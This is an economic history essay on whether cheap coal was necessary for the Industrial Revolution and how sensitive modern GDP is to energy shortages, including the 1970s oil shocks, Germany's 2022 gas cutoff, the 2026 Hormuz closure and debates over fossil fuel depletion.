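Energy per head rose fivefold, from an average of about 600 watts to about 3,000, which is more than the world average today. Energy from all sources other than coal grew 2.5-fold over the three centuries while the population grew more than fivefold, as Wrigley's argument predicts. Without coal, energy per head would therefore have fallen by more than half. Warde had to rely on assumptions for the earlier centuries, so the first rows are rough. Italy in the 1860s used about 17 gigajoules per head a year, close to the figure for England three hundred years earlier.

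The timing of England's shift to coal fits poorly with any simple theory that coal produces growth. Coal overtook firewood in England in the early seventeenth century, according to Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, and by 1700 it supplied half of all energy. Yet *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution* (Stern, Pezzey and Lu, 2020) shows that British GDP per head was flat or falling until about 1660, and grew by only 0.8% to 1.9% a year even in the late nineteenth century. Coal use per head had roughly doubled every fifty years since Tudor times, with no sudden jump when the Industrial Revolution began.

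Wrigley calls the switch to coal a necessary but not sufficient condition of the Industrial Revolution. He thinks historians have spent too much effort on why growth began and too little on why it did not stop, as earlier spells of growth had. He also concedes that the limit set by land was not fixed. English farmers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries fed a population that more than doubled, with little new land and not many more farm workers.

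### Dear labour and cheap coal

Robert Allen, another economic historian, argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that relative prices explain why people developed coal-burning machines in Britain rather than in the Netherlands, Belgium or China. According to Stern and Kander's summary in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (2011), coal was cheap in Britain and labour cost more than elsewhere, so replacing workers with machines was profitable even if the machines wasted a great deal of coal.

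Suppose an engine does the work of ten labourers and burns a ton of coal a day. Leaving aside the cost of the engine, it pays if a ton of coal costs less than ten days' wages. If a ton costs five days' wages in Newcastle and fifteen in a town without a mine nearby, only employers in Newcastle will buy the engine. Once engineers have cut its coal use to a third of a ton a day, it pays in both places. On Allen's account, Britain was where the early, inefficient engines were profitable while people improved them, and other countries adopted them later, when the engines were more efficient and coal was cheaper to transport.

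This gives coal a larger role than Wrigley's argument requires, because cheap coal then explains why some of the inventions were made, as well as what fuelled them. Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China, makes the related point that China had plenty of coal, but in the north, far from its most dynamic regions on the southern coast.

### The case that coal was replaceable

Joel Mokyr attributes modern economic growth to useful knowledge, meaning knowledge of nature and of how to make things work. For most of history, craftsmen could often see that a technique worked without knowing why, so improvements soon ran out. In Mokyr's account, one invention began to lead to the next when people made a habit of explaining techniques scientifically and sharing the explanations. He shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this work. He holds that scarcity affects only the direction of invention,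 and that without coal, inventors would have looked for substitutes.

Mokyr supports this with a calculation about Ireland, which Fernihough and O'Rourke report. Coal cost two to two and a half times as much there as in Britain, but outside metalworking, fuel made up at most 4% of an industry's costs. Expensive coal therefore raised Irish costs by a tenth at most. Lower Irish wages should have more than made up for that, so something else must have kept Ireland from industrialising.

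Mokyr also points out that water power stayed important well into the nineteenth century. British textile mills mechanised with water first, between about 1770 and 1840, but it is less clear how far they could have expanded with it. *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British “Cottonopolis”* attributes part of the cotton industry's switch to steam to a shortage of water power.

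In *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, Clark and Jacks tried to measure the value of England's coal reserves from the rent that mine operators paid landowners on each ton they dug. This rent is the part of the price that pays for the coal itself rather than for extracting it. In more than 200 leases from north-east England, it averaged about a tenth of the price at the pithead. By this measure, rents across the country came to 0.1% of national income in the 1740s and 0.2% in the 1860s, so owning the reserves added a negligible amount to English incomes.

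The low rents also suggest that nobody feared a shortage, since an owner who expected the cheap seams to run out would have kept the coal in the ground to sell later at a higher price. When Clark and Jacks simulate a coalfield where costs rise steeply with depth, rents in the 1740s come to about 42% of the pithead price. They conclude that miners could have dug far more coal long before 1760 if customers had wanted it. Mining itself hardly became more efficient. Without any gain in mining productivity, output in the 1860s would have been 0.2% lower, whereas without the advances in textiles, output per head would have been at least 23% lower.

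Clark and Jacks then imagine England without its coal. If the same coal had been in Ireland or the Netherlands, carrying it all by sea would have cost about 3.9% of GDP. If Europe had had no coal, English households alone would have needed the yearly growth of 25 million acres of woodland by the 1860s, an area nearly as large as all of England's farmland. Forests around the Baltic and in Canada could have supplied the wood at about double the cost of coal, reducing GDP by about 2%. Industry would have lost at least another 4% of GDP if it had kept using as much energy. Fernihough and O'Rourke quote a lower total loss, no more than 4%, from the version of the paper published in 2007.

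The result about rents is convincing on how much coal's owners gained, but it is little guide to the value of having coal at all. Drinking water is cheap where it is plentiful, yet people cannot live without it. Rents were low because coal was abundant, and Wrigley thinks this abundance is what mattered.

The timber calculation addresses the value of having coal, but it is less secure. Clark and Jacks assume that an acre of woodland yields as much energy each year as 0.87 tons of coal. By the early 1850s miners in England and Wales dug about 61 million tonnes of coal a year, which would have taken some 70 million acres of woodland to replace, more than twice the area of England. France, Belgium and Germany would also have wanted Baltic timber, and Clark and Jacks admit that the calculation gets weaker the further it moves from what happened.

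A one-time loss of 6% of GDP would equal only about three years of growth at 2%. Coal could therefore have mattered much only if more expensive energy had also slowed later growth, for instance by reducing the incentive to invent new machines. Stern, Pezzey and Lu criticise Clark and Jacks for leaving out this possibility.

### What happened to cities near coal

Fernihough and O'Rourke set out to test the importance of coal statistically. Nobody has income figures for the regions of Europe that go back far enough, so they used the populations of 2,147 cities between 1300 and 1900. They measured the distance from each city to the nearest of 124 major coalfields and asked whether being close to coal began to matter once people had engines and furnaces that used it. In simplified form their equation is

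$$\ln P_{it} = a_i + g_t + b\,(\ln C_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \text{controls}.$$

$P_{it}$ is the population of city $i$ in year $t$. $a_i$ captures anything permanent about the city, such as being a capital, and $g_t$ captures whatever affected all cities in that year. $C_i$ is the city's closeness to coal, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after a chosen date, such as 1750, and 0 before it, so $b$ measures how much more closeness to coal mattered after that date than before. The controls include rivers, coasts, soils, terrain and the changing borders of states.

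Comparing the growth of cities near and far from coal could mislead, because miners may have looked for coal near cities that were already large. To get round this, Fernihough and O'Rourke use an instrument, which is a variable that should affect city growth only through coal. They chose the distance to rock from the Carboniferous period, roughly 300 million years ago, when much of Europe's coal formed. Cities could not influence where that rock lay. They first predict each city's closeness to coal from its closeness to the rock, and then test whether cities with greater predicted closeness grew faster. This also reduces the error that comes from measuring access to coal by straight-line distance. The method would fail if the rock helped cities grow in some other way, such as by supplying iron ore, which it often held in Britain.

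Before the eighteenth century they found no consistent link between coal and city size. After 1750, a city ten times closer to coal than another was about 60% larger than otherwise expected. They attribute 61% of the growth in Europe's city populations between 1750 and 1900 to coal-using technology, or 43% if they leave out the United Kingdom. The share is 35% without the instrument and ranges from 30% to 99% with it, depending on the starting date, the sample and whether the calculation lets neighbouring cities affect each other's growth.

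The finding that coal came to matter is much firmer than the figure of 61%. To calculate the share, Fernihough and O'Rourke remove the effect of coal from each city's population in 1900. Because they define closeness as 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometres, this is equivalent to moving every city 10,000 kilometres from the nearest coalfield. Moving the cities 1,000 kilometres away instead would have made the estimated populations without coal about 60% larger, and coal's share of the growth a good deal smaller. Stern, Pezzey and Lu note that Kelly and co-authors found contradictory evidence in 2015.

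City size is also only a proxy for income. A growing city usually offers work, but its people may be no richer than those elsewhere. Some may also have come from places that shrank as a result. When a worker moves from a city far from coal to one near it, the gap between the two cities widens, but Europe's urban population stays the same. Fernihough and O'Rourke accept that they tested the effect on growth only indirectly.

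Coal could also slow a city's growth. The economist Walker Hanlon compared British cities between 1851 and 1911 and found that heavy industrial use of coal greatly slowed employment growth, according to the Economics Observatory. Smoke made cities less attractive to workers and may have made them less productive. With Brian Beach, Hanlon also estimated that industrial coal accounted for about a third of the extra infant deaths in towns in the 1850s. These results are compatible with Fernihough and O'Rourke's, because smoke offset only part of the advantage a city gained from having cheap coal nearby.

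### A growth model with energy in it

If coal mattered so much in the nineteenth century, it is odd that most economists can explain growth since 1950 without mentioning energy. David Stern and Astrid Kander offer an explanation that covers both periods. They add energy to the standard model of growth, in which output depends on labour, capital and technology:

$$Y = \left[\gamma_V^{1/\sigma}\left(A_L^{\beta}L^{\beta}K^{1-\beta}\right)^{\phi} + \gamma_E^{1/\sigma}\left(A_E E\right)^{\phi}\right]^{1/\phi}, \qquad \phi = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

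$Y$ is output, $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, and $E$ is energy. $A_L$ and $A_E$ measure how well technology uses labour and energy. The exponent $\beta$ is labour's share of the income that labour and capital earn, and $\gamma_V$ and $\gamma_E$ are weights that add up to 1. The product $A_E E$ is effective energy, which rises if people burn more fuel, use better fuel or get more out of it.

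The important number is $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between energy and the combination of labour and capital. It is the percentage by which firms cut energy use, relative to the other inputs, when the relative price of energy rises by 1%. If $\sigma$ is below 1, energy is hard to replace and $\phi$ is negative. Each term in the brackets then gets smaller as its input grows, so the scarcest input has the most influence on output.

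A numerical example shows what follows. Write $V$ for the labour and capital combined and $Z$ for effective energy, and take $\sigma = 0.5$, $\gamma_V = 0.9$ and $\gamma_E = 0.1$. The formula becomes

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.81/V + 0.01/Z}.$$

| With $V = 1$ | Energy scarce ($Z = 0.01$) | Energy abundant ($Z = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.55 | 1.22 |
| Gain from doubling labour and capital | 29% | 98% |
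| Gain from doubling energy | 38% | 0.6% |

In the economy with little energy, output can never exceed 1, even if people add workers and machines or invent ways to make labour more productive. Growth can then continue only if effective energy rises. In the economy with abundant energy, extra energy is worth almost nothing, and growth depends on labour, capital and the technology that goes with them. An economist who studied only the second economy could leave energy out of the model with little effect on the results.

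Stern and Kander estimate $\sigma$ for Sweden at between 0.64 and 0.69, using data from the 1850s to the 1990s. One reason to think it is below 1 is that Swedish spending on energy, including food, fodder and firewood, fell from around 90% of GDP in 1800 to just over 10% in 2000. In a one-sector economy with $\sigma$ equal to 1, that share would have stayed the same. Stern and Kander acknowledge that a shift from an energy-intensive traditional sector to a modern one might also explain the fall.

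They then simulate what Swedish GDP per head would have been in 2000 if some factors had stayed as they were in 1800. With total energy use fixed, it would have been 42% of its actual level. With no improvement in the technology of using energy, it would have been 24%, and with no improvement in the technology of using labour, 28%. If the quantity of energy, its quality and its technology had all stayed the same, GDP per head would have fallen to a third of its 1800 level, partly because the population roughly quadrupled. The energy variables accounted for most of the growth before 1900, and technology that raised the productivity of labour became the main source of growth in the second half of the twentieth century.

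These simulations keep saving, population and other inventions on their actual paths, although Swedes with no extra energy would surely have had fewer children or looked harder for substitutes. The estimates also imply that labour-related technology got worse in the late nineteenth century, which is hard to believe. Stern and Kander suspect that the true $\sigma$ is a little lower than they estimate, in which case scarce energy would limit growth even more. The general mechanism seems sound to me, but I would treat the percentages as rough. The model also implies that energy could constrain growth again if the supply shrank.

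### Why inventors turned to coal

Stern and Kander take inventions as given, while Stern, Pezzey and Lu ask why inventors would work on coal at all. Their formal model uses reasoning like Allen's, but with scarce wood in place of expensive labour. One part of the model economy makes goods with wood, which comes in a fixed amount each year, and another makes goods with coal, which is available in any amount at a constant price. Both assumptions roughly match the historical record. England burned about as much firewood in 1800 as in 1560, and charcoal prices rose steeply from the early seventeenth century while coal prices stayed fairly stable.

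Inventors in the model develop machines for whichever part of the economy offers more profit. As the population grows, wood becomes scarcer and more expensive, so customers switch to goods made with coal, and the larger market draws more inventors to coal-using machines. Those machines make coal goods cheaper, which enlarges the market again. Earlier models assumed that coal technology was naturally more productive or improved faster. Stern, Pezzey and Lu drop that assumption and still get an industrial revolution in most cases, including a simulation they fitted to Britain between 1560 and 1900.

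In the model, inventors keep improving wood-using machines and growth stays slow forever if wood is plentiful at the start, the population grows slowly, and customers can easily replace coal goods with wood goods. This contradicts Mokyr's view that scarcity only affects the direction of invention, because here it also affects how fast the economy grows. But the model leaves out wages, institutions and the spread of scientific knowledge, so it cannot show that scarce wood mattered more than they did. It does show that a modest difference in fuel costs could have had large effects over centuries, a possibility that Clark and Jacks left out.

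### Necessary, accelerating or sufficient?

Coal was not sufficient for modern economic growth, a point on which Wrigley and Mokyr agree. The English had mined it since the Middle Ages and got half their energy from it by 1700, decades before sustained growth took hold. China had large deposits but no industrial revolution of its own. Someone had to invent the coke furnace and the steam engine, and other people had to be able to build, finance and improve them.

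There is good evidence that coal accelerated growth. Cities near coalfields pulled ahead only when the new technology arrived, and in Sweden rising effective energy accounts for most of the growth before 1900. Even Clark and Jacks find that doing without coal would have reduced GDP by several per cent, and they do not count any effect on invention. The size of the effect is uncertain because each estimate assumes that, without coal, people would have behaved much as they did.

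Coal was probably not needed to start the Industrial Revolution, since the first textile factories ran on water and fuel was a small part of their costs. But growth on the scale that Britain had reached by 1870 very likely required some large source of energy beyond the yearly growth of plants, and coal was the only one that people in the nineteenth century knew how to use on that scale. British land could not have grown enough wood to supply that much energy, and imported timber would have had to supply several industrialising countries at once. A society that already understood electricity would have other options, although rebuilding industry without easily mined coal could still be much harder than building it was the first time.

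## How much does today's economy depend on cheap energy?

Nearly everything people make or move takes energy, yet buyers spend only a small part of their income on it. In 1972, the year before the first oil crisis, all the crude oil sold in the world cost 1.8% of world GDP. Some economists conclude that a rich economy could lose much of its energy without much harm. Others reply that some activities, such as moving goods by diesel lorry, stop without fuel, however little the fuel costs.

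### What the cost share implies

The case for calm rests on a theorem that the American economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. It concerns an industry whose productivity changes by a small percentage. In an economy with efficient markets, GDP then changes by that percentage multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. Applied to a change in the supply of energy, the rule is roughly

$$\Delta \ln Y \approx s_E \,\Delta \ln E,$$

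where $Y$ is GDP, $E$ is the quantity of energy and $s_E$ is spending on energy divided by GDP. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A firm keeps buying energy until the last unit adds only as much to its revenue as the unit costs.
2. The price of energy therefore measures how much output the economy would lose with one unit less.
3. If the economy loses a small quantity of energy, it loses output worth that quantity times the price.
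4. Dividing by GDP gives the share of GDP spent on energy times the percentage cut.

If energy costs 5% of GDP and supply falls by 10%, GDP falls by 0.5%, which is about three months of growth at 2% a year. When economists use the same calculation to explain growth, energy use that rises by 2% a year adds only 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. They then attribute most of the growth that labour and capital cannot explain to a residual called total factor productivity, which they usually interpret as technology.

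The theorem requires competitive markets. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) shows that it generally fails when firms carry costly debt and lack full information about shocks. The more important limitation here is that the theorem is exact only for very small changes.

### When energy is hard to replace

Losing a tenth of America's electricity would do more damage than losing a tenth of Walmart, because shoppers can go to another supermarket but few firms have another source of electricity. Hulten's theorem predicts equal damage, since Walmart and the whole electricity industry each have sales of about 4% of American GDP, as Baqaee and Farhi (2019) point out in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*.

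When energy supply falls, people first give up the least valuable uses, such as a weekend drive or extra heating, and only a deeper cut stops factories. Each further unit lost is worth more than the last, so the price of energy rises. How fast it rises depends on the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs. The table shows the loss of GDP in the production function used earlier for coal, if energy starts at 5% of costs and the quantities of labour and capital stay the same.

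| Elasticity of substitution | Loss with 10% less energy | Loss with 30% less energy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-share rule alone | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 18.1% |
| 0 (no substitution) | 10% | 30% |

The cost-share rule is a good guide to the effect of a small cut in energy unless substitution is almost impossible, but for a large cut it can be wrong by a factor of ten. The loss from a large cut depends heavily on whether the elasticity of substitution is nearer 0.5 or 0.05, and over a few months the lower figure may be more realistic. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) models 174 American industries, with an average elasticity across all inputs of 0.49 and an elasticity below 1 in 86% of industries. Baqaee and Farhi cite estimates close to zero for substitution among the materials and services that firms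 buy from each other. In their own model of 88 industries, a large fall in the productivity of oil and gas reduces GDP far more than an equal fall in retail trade, although the two industries have similar sales.

Their method for measuring the extra loss after the event is simple. If an input is hard to replace, its price rises by more than its quantity falls, so its share of GDP goes up. Using the average of the shares before and after the shock captures most of the effect that Hulten's theorem leaves out:

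$$\Delta \ln Y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{before}} + s_{\text{after}}\right)\Delta \ln E.$$

They apply this to the 1970s, when the oil exporters' cartel OPEC restricted supply and the price of crude rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $11 in 1974, then to $31 after a second round of cuts in 1979. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP to 7.6%, while world oil production fell 13% below its trend. Multiplying the 13% shortfall by oil's original share of GDP gives a loss of 0.23% of world GDP ($1.8\% \times 13\%$). Using the average share of 4.7% gives 0.61%.

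The multiple of 2.6 is more secure than the 0.61%, because it does not depend on the size of the shock, and Baqaee and Farhi admit that one can quibble with the 13%. A draft of the same paper (Baqaee and Farhi 2017) put the loss at 0.7% by the simple rule and 2.4% with the correction. But the multiple depends on the assumption that scarcity caused the whole rise in oil's share. In the formula behind the table, a 13% shortfall would raise the share that much only if the elasticity were about 0.08. Fear of further cuts probably drove up the price as well, in which case oil was somewhat easier to replace and the true loss was smaller.

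Even the corrected figure is small beside the recession that followed, in which American GDP fell by about 3% between late 1973 and early 1975. Baqaee and Farhi leave out lost jobs and cancelled investment, and say that both would make the loss larger. Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Mark Watson argued in 1997 that much of the damage from oil shocks came from central banks raising interest rates to fight the resulting inflation. If so, scarce oil by itself does less damage than the 1970s suggest.

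### Useful work instead of raw energy

Robert Ayres, a physicist who turned to economics, and his colleague Benjamin Warr think the cost share is wrong even in normal times. In *Accounting for growth* (2005) they replaced raw energy with useful work, essentially the energy left after conversion losses. Americans got several times as much useful work from a ton of fuel at the end of the twentieth century as at the beginning, so useful work grew much faster than fuel use.

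Ayres and Warr put useful work, $U$, into a production function that the physicist Reiner Kümmel had devised:

$$Y = A\,U \exp\left[a\left(2 - \frac{L+U}{K}\right) + ab\left(\frac{L}{U} - 1\right)\right].$$

$L$ and $K$ are labour and capital, all measured relative to a base year, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data. With this equation they reproduced American GDP from 1900 to the mid-1970s almost exactly, with no residual for technology. A gap between the equation and actual GDP opened afterwards, and they suggested that information technology might explain it.

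The equation gives useful work a weight many times larger than energy's share of costs. If useful work grows by 3% a year, a weight of 5% yields 0.15 percentage points of growth, while a weight of 60% yields 1.8 points, most of the growth in a typical rich country. Ayres and Warr justify the larger weight by arguing that firms cannot adjust their inputs freely. A factory cannot freely replace a machine's electricity with workers as prices change, so the price of energy need not equal what it adds to output. This is a reasonable objection to the first step in the argument for Hulten's theorem, but it does not establish how large the weight should be.

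That weight comes from the fit between useful work and GDP, which both rose for most of a century. But GDP could be driving useful work, since richer people buy more cars, heating and appliances. In 2010 Warr and Ayres tested whether past values of each series help to predict the other, and found that useful work predicted American GDP but GDP did not predict useful work. Stephan Bruns, Christian Gross and David Stern reviewed the large literature of such tests in *Is There Really Granger Causality Between Energy Use and Output?* (2014). They found no genuine effect in the literature as a whole, once they allowed for journals' preference for positive results and for models with too many variables for the data. The one robust effect, in studies that controlled for energy prices, was of output on energy use.

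A close fit is also fairly easy to get, because the equation calculates output as useful work multiplied by a correction with fitted parameters. Ayres and Warr also remove technology from the residual partly by moving it into useful work, which rose largely because engineers built better engines, turbines and motors. Their result is good evidence that much twentieth-century technical progress consisted of better ways to use energy, but weak evidence that a given loss of fuel would reduce GDP by several times its cost share.

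### Germany without Russian gas

In early 2022, Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports. After it invaded Ukraine, politicians argued over whether to stop buying Russian gas, and Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and colleagues estimated the cost to Germany in *What if?* (2022). They assumed Germany could replace some of the lost gas at once but would still be about 30% short. Gas was a little over 1% of German spending, so the cost-share rule gives a loss of about 0.4% for a shortfall of that size. A detailed model with trade between industries and countries also gave a loss of less than 1%. Because nobody knew how easily factories could do without gas, they added a cruder model that allowed very little substitution, and their final estimate was a loss of 0.5% to 3% of GDP.

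Many people thought this estimate was far too low. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models, the head of the chemicals company BASF warned of destroying the whole economy, and the economist Tom Krebs estimated a loss of 3% to 8%.

Germany never imposed an embargo, but Russia reduced its deliveries from June and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. That winter Germans used about a fifth less gas than usual. GDP grew by 1.8% in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023. Before the invasion, the government had expected growth of 3.6% for 2022. The shortfall was a little under 2 percentage points, and part of it came from other effects of the war and from higher interest rates. The shortfall was within the range that Bachmann and colleagues gave, and far from the predictions of ruin.

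The forecast held up partly because the cut-off came months later than modelled, which gave Germany time to fill its gas storage. The winter was also mild, and the government spent heavily to protect households and firms. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals fell by nearly a fifth, but manufacturing as a whole fell much less, because firms bought gas-intensive products like ammonia from abroad. The world as a whole cannot do that, so the German case provides little evidence about a shortage that affects every country at once.

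German GDP shrank again in 2024, leaving it barely larger than before the pandemic. More expensive energy is one likely reason, along with Chinese competition and weak domestic investment, but no one has cleanly separated their effects.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of global oil and gas supplies, according to Fortune (2026). The closure caused a worldwide shortage. According to *Progress and peril* (2026), the annual economic report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, it removed more than 10 million barrels of crude a day, or 13% of normal supply, compared with about 8% in the crises of the 1970s.

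The price of oil rose much less than in the 1970s. Brent crude, the international benchmark, went from $59.96 a barrel in early January to $118.35 on 31 March, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026). AsiaOne's *Brent settles at lowest since before start of Iran war* (2026) reports that it had fallen to $73.74 by 24 June as stranded tankers left the strait. But the conflict continued and prices climbed again, with Brent closing at $91.63 on 4 December, according to Reuters' *Oil falls after US employment declines, crude inventories build* (2026). The BIS attributes the smaller rise to releases from oil reserves and to traders' belief that the crisis would be short. It also notes that energy intensity has fallen by more than half in some countries over two decades, which makes their output less sensitive to the oil price.

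In its latest full forecast, published in October, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects oil to average about $96 a barrel in 2026, nearly 41% more than in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). It expects world growth to slow from 3.5% to 3.1%, and growth in developing and emerging economies to slow from 4.5% to 3.7% before recovering to 4.4% in 2027.

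The IMF also estimated that the closure itself would have taken 0.9 percentage points off world growth in 2026 if nobody had responded, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). Rerouted Gulf exports, extra production elsewhere, oil stocks and lower oil use per unit of output reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

The cost-share rule can be applied to the same event. Before the war the world used about 100 million barrels of oil a day at about $68 each, or roughly 2% of world GDP, so losing 13% of that oil for a year would cost about 0.3% of GDP. The IMF's figure before any response is three times as large, a multiple similar to the one Baqaee and Farhi found for the 1970s. The similarity is partly luck, because the closure also held up natural gas, fertiliser and plastics, which the calculation leaves out. Still, the comparison suggests that the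 rule gives the right order of magnitude but underestimates the loss.

### Why 2026 is not a clean test

The ideal test would compare the world economy with an identical one in which the strait had stayed open. The closest substitute is the forecast the IMF would have published without the war. *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities* (Gourinchas, 2026) puts that forecast at 3.4% growth for 2026. The current forecast is 3.1%, a difference of 0.3 points, the same as the IMF's own estimate.

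But companies are also spending enormous sums on data centres and chips for artificial intelligence, and Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports that the IMF's latest upgrade is largely due to this spending. Without the war, any boost from AI since April would have raised growth above 3.4%. The subtraction therefore understates the cost of the closure by the size of that boost.

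Comparing countries does not separate the effects of the two shocks, because they often hit the same places. Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand imported 60% to 70% of their oil from the Gulf, according to the BIS. Lawder reports that they are also among the countries whose forecasts the IMF raised most clearly because they supply AI hardware. Someone who plotted growth in 2026 against dependence on Gulf oil might conclude from these three that losing that oil does no harm. Poorer energy importers with no part in the AI boom are a better guide to the effect of energy alone. They face higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes, though the strong dollar and heavy debts also contribute to these problems.

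Much of the danger in an energy shock seems to come from its effects on prices and finance. In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) included a severe scenario in which the energy disruption lasted into 2027, people came to expect high inflation, and lenders tightened credit. World growth in that scenario was around 2% in both 2026 and 2027. The IMF now assumes that the strait will stay closed until March 2027, so the energy part of the scenario has come true. The other two parts mostly have not, and expected growth is a full point higher than in the scenario.

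### A price spike and permanently dearer energy

Oil shocks are the best available evidence on how GDP responds to energy, but the shortages were sudden and mostly temporary. A forecast for this century must consider that energy may become permanently more expensive, which differs from a temporary shortage in several ways.

During a short price spike, people draw on stocks, leave plants idle and put off purchases, and most of the lost output returns with the supply. The Gulf producers are an extreme example. The IMF expects Iraq's economy to shrink by 16.0% in 2026 and grow by 19.0% in 2027, and Qatar's to shrink by 15.6% and then grow by 18.8%, according to IANS's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026). Both economies would return almost exactly to their 2025 size, but they would have lost two years of growth. Physical damage could make the loss last longer.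 The BIS reports that attacks cut Qatar's capacity to export liquefied gas by 17%, and that full repair may take up to five years.

When energy prices stay high, people gradually buy smaller cars, insulate their houses and replace gas boilers. This is why Stern and Kander found an elasticity of 0.64 to 0.69 for Sweden over a century and a half, while evidence from the 1970s suggests one closer to 0.1. The same price therefore does less damage per year once people have adapted, but the damage continues for as long as the price stays high. In *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026), the International Energy Agency argues that how much the crisis changes depends mainly on how long it lasts.

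As a rough calculation, suppose that energy is 5% of GDP, the elasticity is 0.5, and the real cost of energy doubles and stays there. Income ends up permanently about 4% lower than it would have been, a loss of about two years' growth at 2%, but then grows at its old rate. If the cost instead rises by 2% every year for 75 years, energy's share of GDP doubles to 10% and income ends up about 10% lower, so an economy that would have become 4.4 times as rich becomes 4.0 times as rich.

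In that case, the rising share makes each further price increase hurt more. Baqaee and Farhi find the same mechanism in American history, where industries with slow productivity growth came to make up a growing share of the economy. They calculate that total factor productivity rose by 68% between 1948 and 2014, but would have risen by 87% if industries' shares had stayed the same. Energy could slow productivity growth in the same way if it improved more slowly than everything else for a long time.

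The calculation probably understates the loss because people who earn less also save and build less. Including this effect would make the loss perhaps 50% larger. The calculation also assumes that energy is always for sale at some price. The last rows of the table show that a shortage of half the energy supply has very different effects from a doubling of the price.

The weakest assumption in the cost-share estimate is that inventors would carry on as before if energy became expensive. The 1970s offer a little evidence on this. Productivity growth in the United States slowed sharply after 1973, and many people blamed oil. But the real price of crude was back at its old level by 1986, and productivity growth did not revive until the mid-1990s. Either the slowdown had other causes, or expensive energy did damage that cheap energy could not quickly repair. Stern, Pezzey and Lu's model of the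 Industrial Revolution, in which the price of fuel affects how much people invent as well as what they invent, allows for the second possibility, and no estimate based on cost shares can rule it out.

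## Can growth continue without fossil fuels?

An oil shock reduces an economy's energy supply for a few months or years, whereas ending the use of coal, oil and gas would permanently remove most of today's supply over decades. Some people who think growth could not survive this expect the fuels to run out before anything replaces them, and others think that sunlight, wind and nuclear power cannot do everything that fossil fuels do. A few argue that physical limits will stop growth within several centuries, whatever the source of energy.

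### How much is left

Reserves are deposits that companies know about and could extract profitably with today's technology at today's prices. Resources also include deposits that cost too much to extract now and those that geologists only expect to exist. Higher prices or better drilling technology can turn resources into reserves, so reserves can grow even as the amount of oil in the ground shrinks.

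In 1980 the world's proved oil reserves were about 680 billion barrels, enough for roughly 30 years at that year's rate of use. People burned over a trillion barrels in the next four decades, yet BP's 2021 *Statistical Review* put reserves at about 1,730 billion barrels, enough for more than 50 years. Some of the increase is doubtful, because several OPEC governments sharply raised their declared reserves in the 1980s without announcing matching discoveries, at a time when higher figures could help them claim larger production quotas. Much of the rest is heavy oil in Canada and Venezuela, which takes more energy to extract. Coal reserves would last about 140 years, and coal resources are perhaps twenty times larger.

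Dividing reserves by yearly use gives a misleading date, because use changes. If a stock would last $S$ years at today's rate and use grows at a rate $r$, it lasts

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + rS)}{r}$$

years. Fifty years' worth of oil would last about 35 years if use grew by 2% a year. If use fell by 2% a year the oil would never run out, because all future use would add up to just fifty years of today's. Exhaustion therefore threatens growth only if people fail to find replacements while the stock is still large.

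Physical limits can still affect a single region. M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted in 1956 that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970, and it did peak in 1970. But in 2018 production passed the old record because companies had learned to get oil out of shale, which increased the recoverable total that Hubbert had assumed was fixed.

### *The Limits to Growth* and its tests

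The best-known argument that depletion will end growth is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for the Club of Rome, a group of business leaders, officials and scientists. Their computer model, World3, simulates population, industrial output, food, pollution and a single stock of non-renewable resources.

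In the model's standard run, which continues the trends of 1900 to 1970, resource depletion reduces industrial investment. Industry uses 5% of its capital to obtain resources while more than 60% of them remain. The share rises to 10% when half remain, 50% when 30% remain and 90% when 10% remain. Industry then has too little capital left to replace worn-out machines, so output falls. Farming and health care depend on industry, so food supplies shrink, death rates rise and population declines later in the twenty-first century.

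The standard run starts with enough resources for 250 years of use at the 1970 rate. With twice that amount, industry grows for longer, but pollution rather than resource depletion causes the collapse. Only runs that combine better technology with deliberate limits on population and industry avoid collapse.

One table in *The Limits to Growth* showed that known oil reserves would last 20 years if use kept growing by 3.9% a year, or 50 years if there were five times as much oil. It did not predict that oil would run out by 1992, as critics often say. *Models of Doom*, written by a group at the University of Sussex in 1973, made a better criticism. When the group let resource discovery, recycling and pollution control in the model improve by one or two per cent every year, the collapse was postponed indefinitely. The economist William Nordhaus complained in the same year that an earlier version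 of the model contained almost no data, and no prices to make people economise on scarce materials.

Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) compared four World3 scenarios with data on ten variables, such as population, food per head and industrial output. Growth halts within a decade or two in both of the scenarios that fit best. The one with doubled resources ends in collapse, while output declines more gently in the one with very rapid technological progress. The scenario in which humanity deliberately stabilises fit worst.

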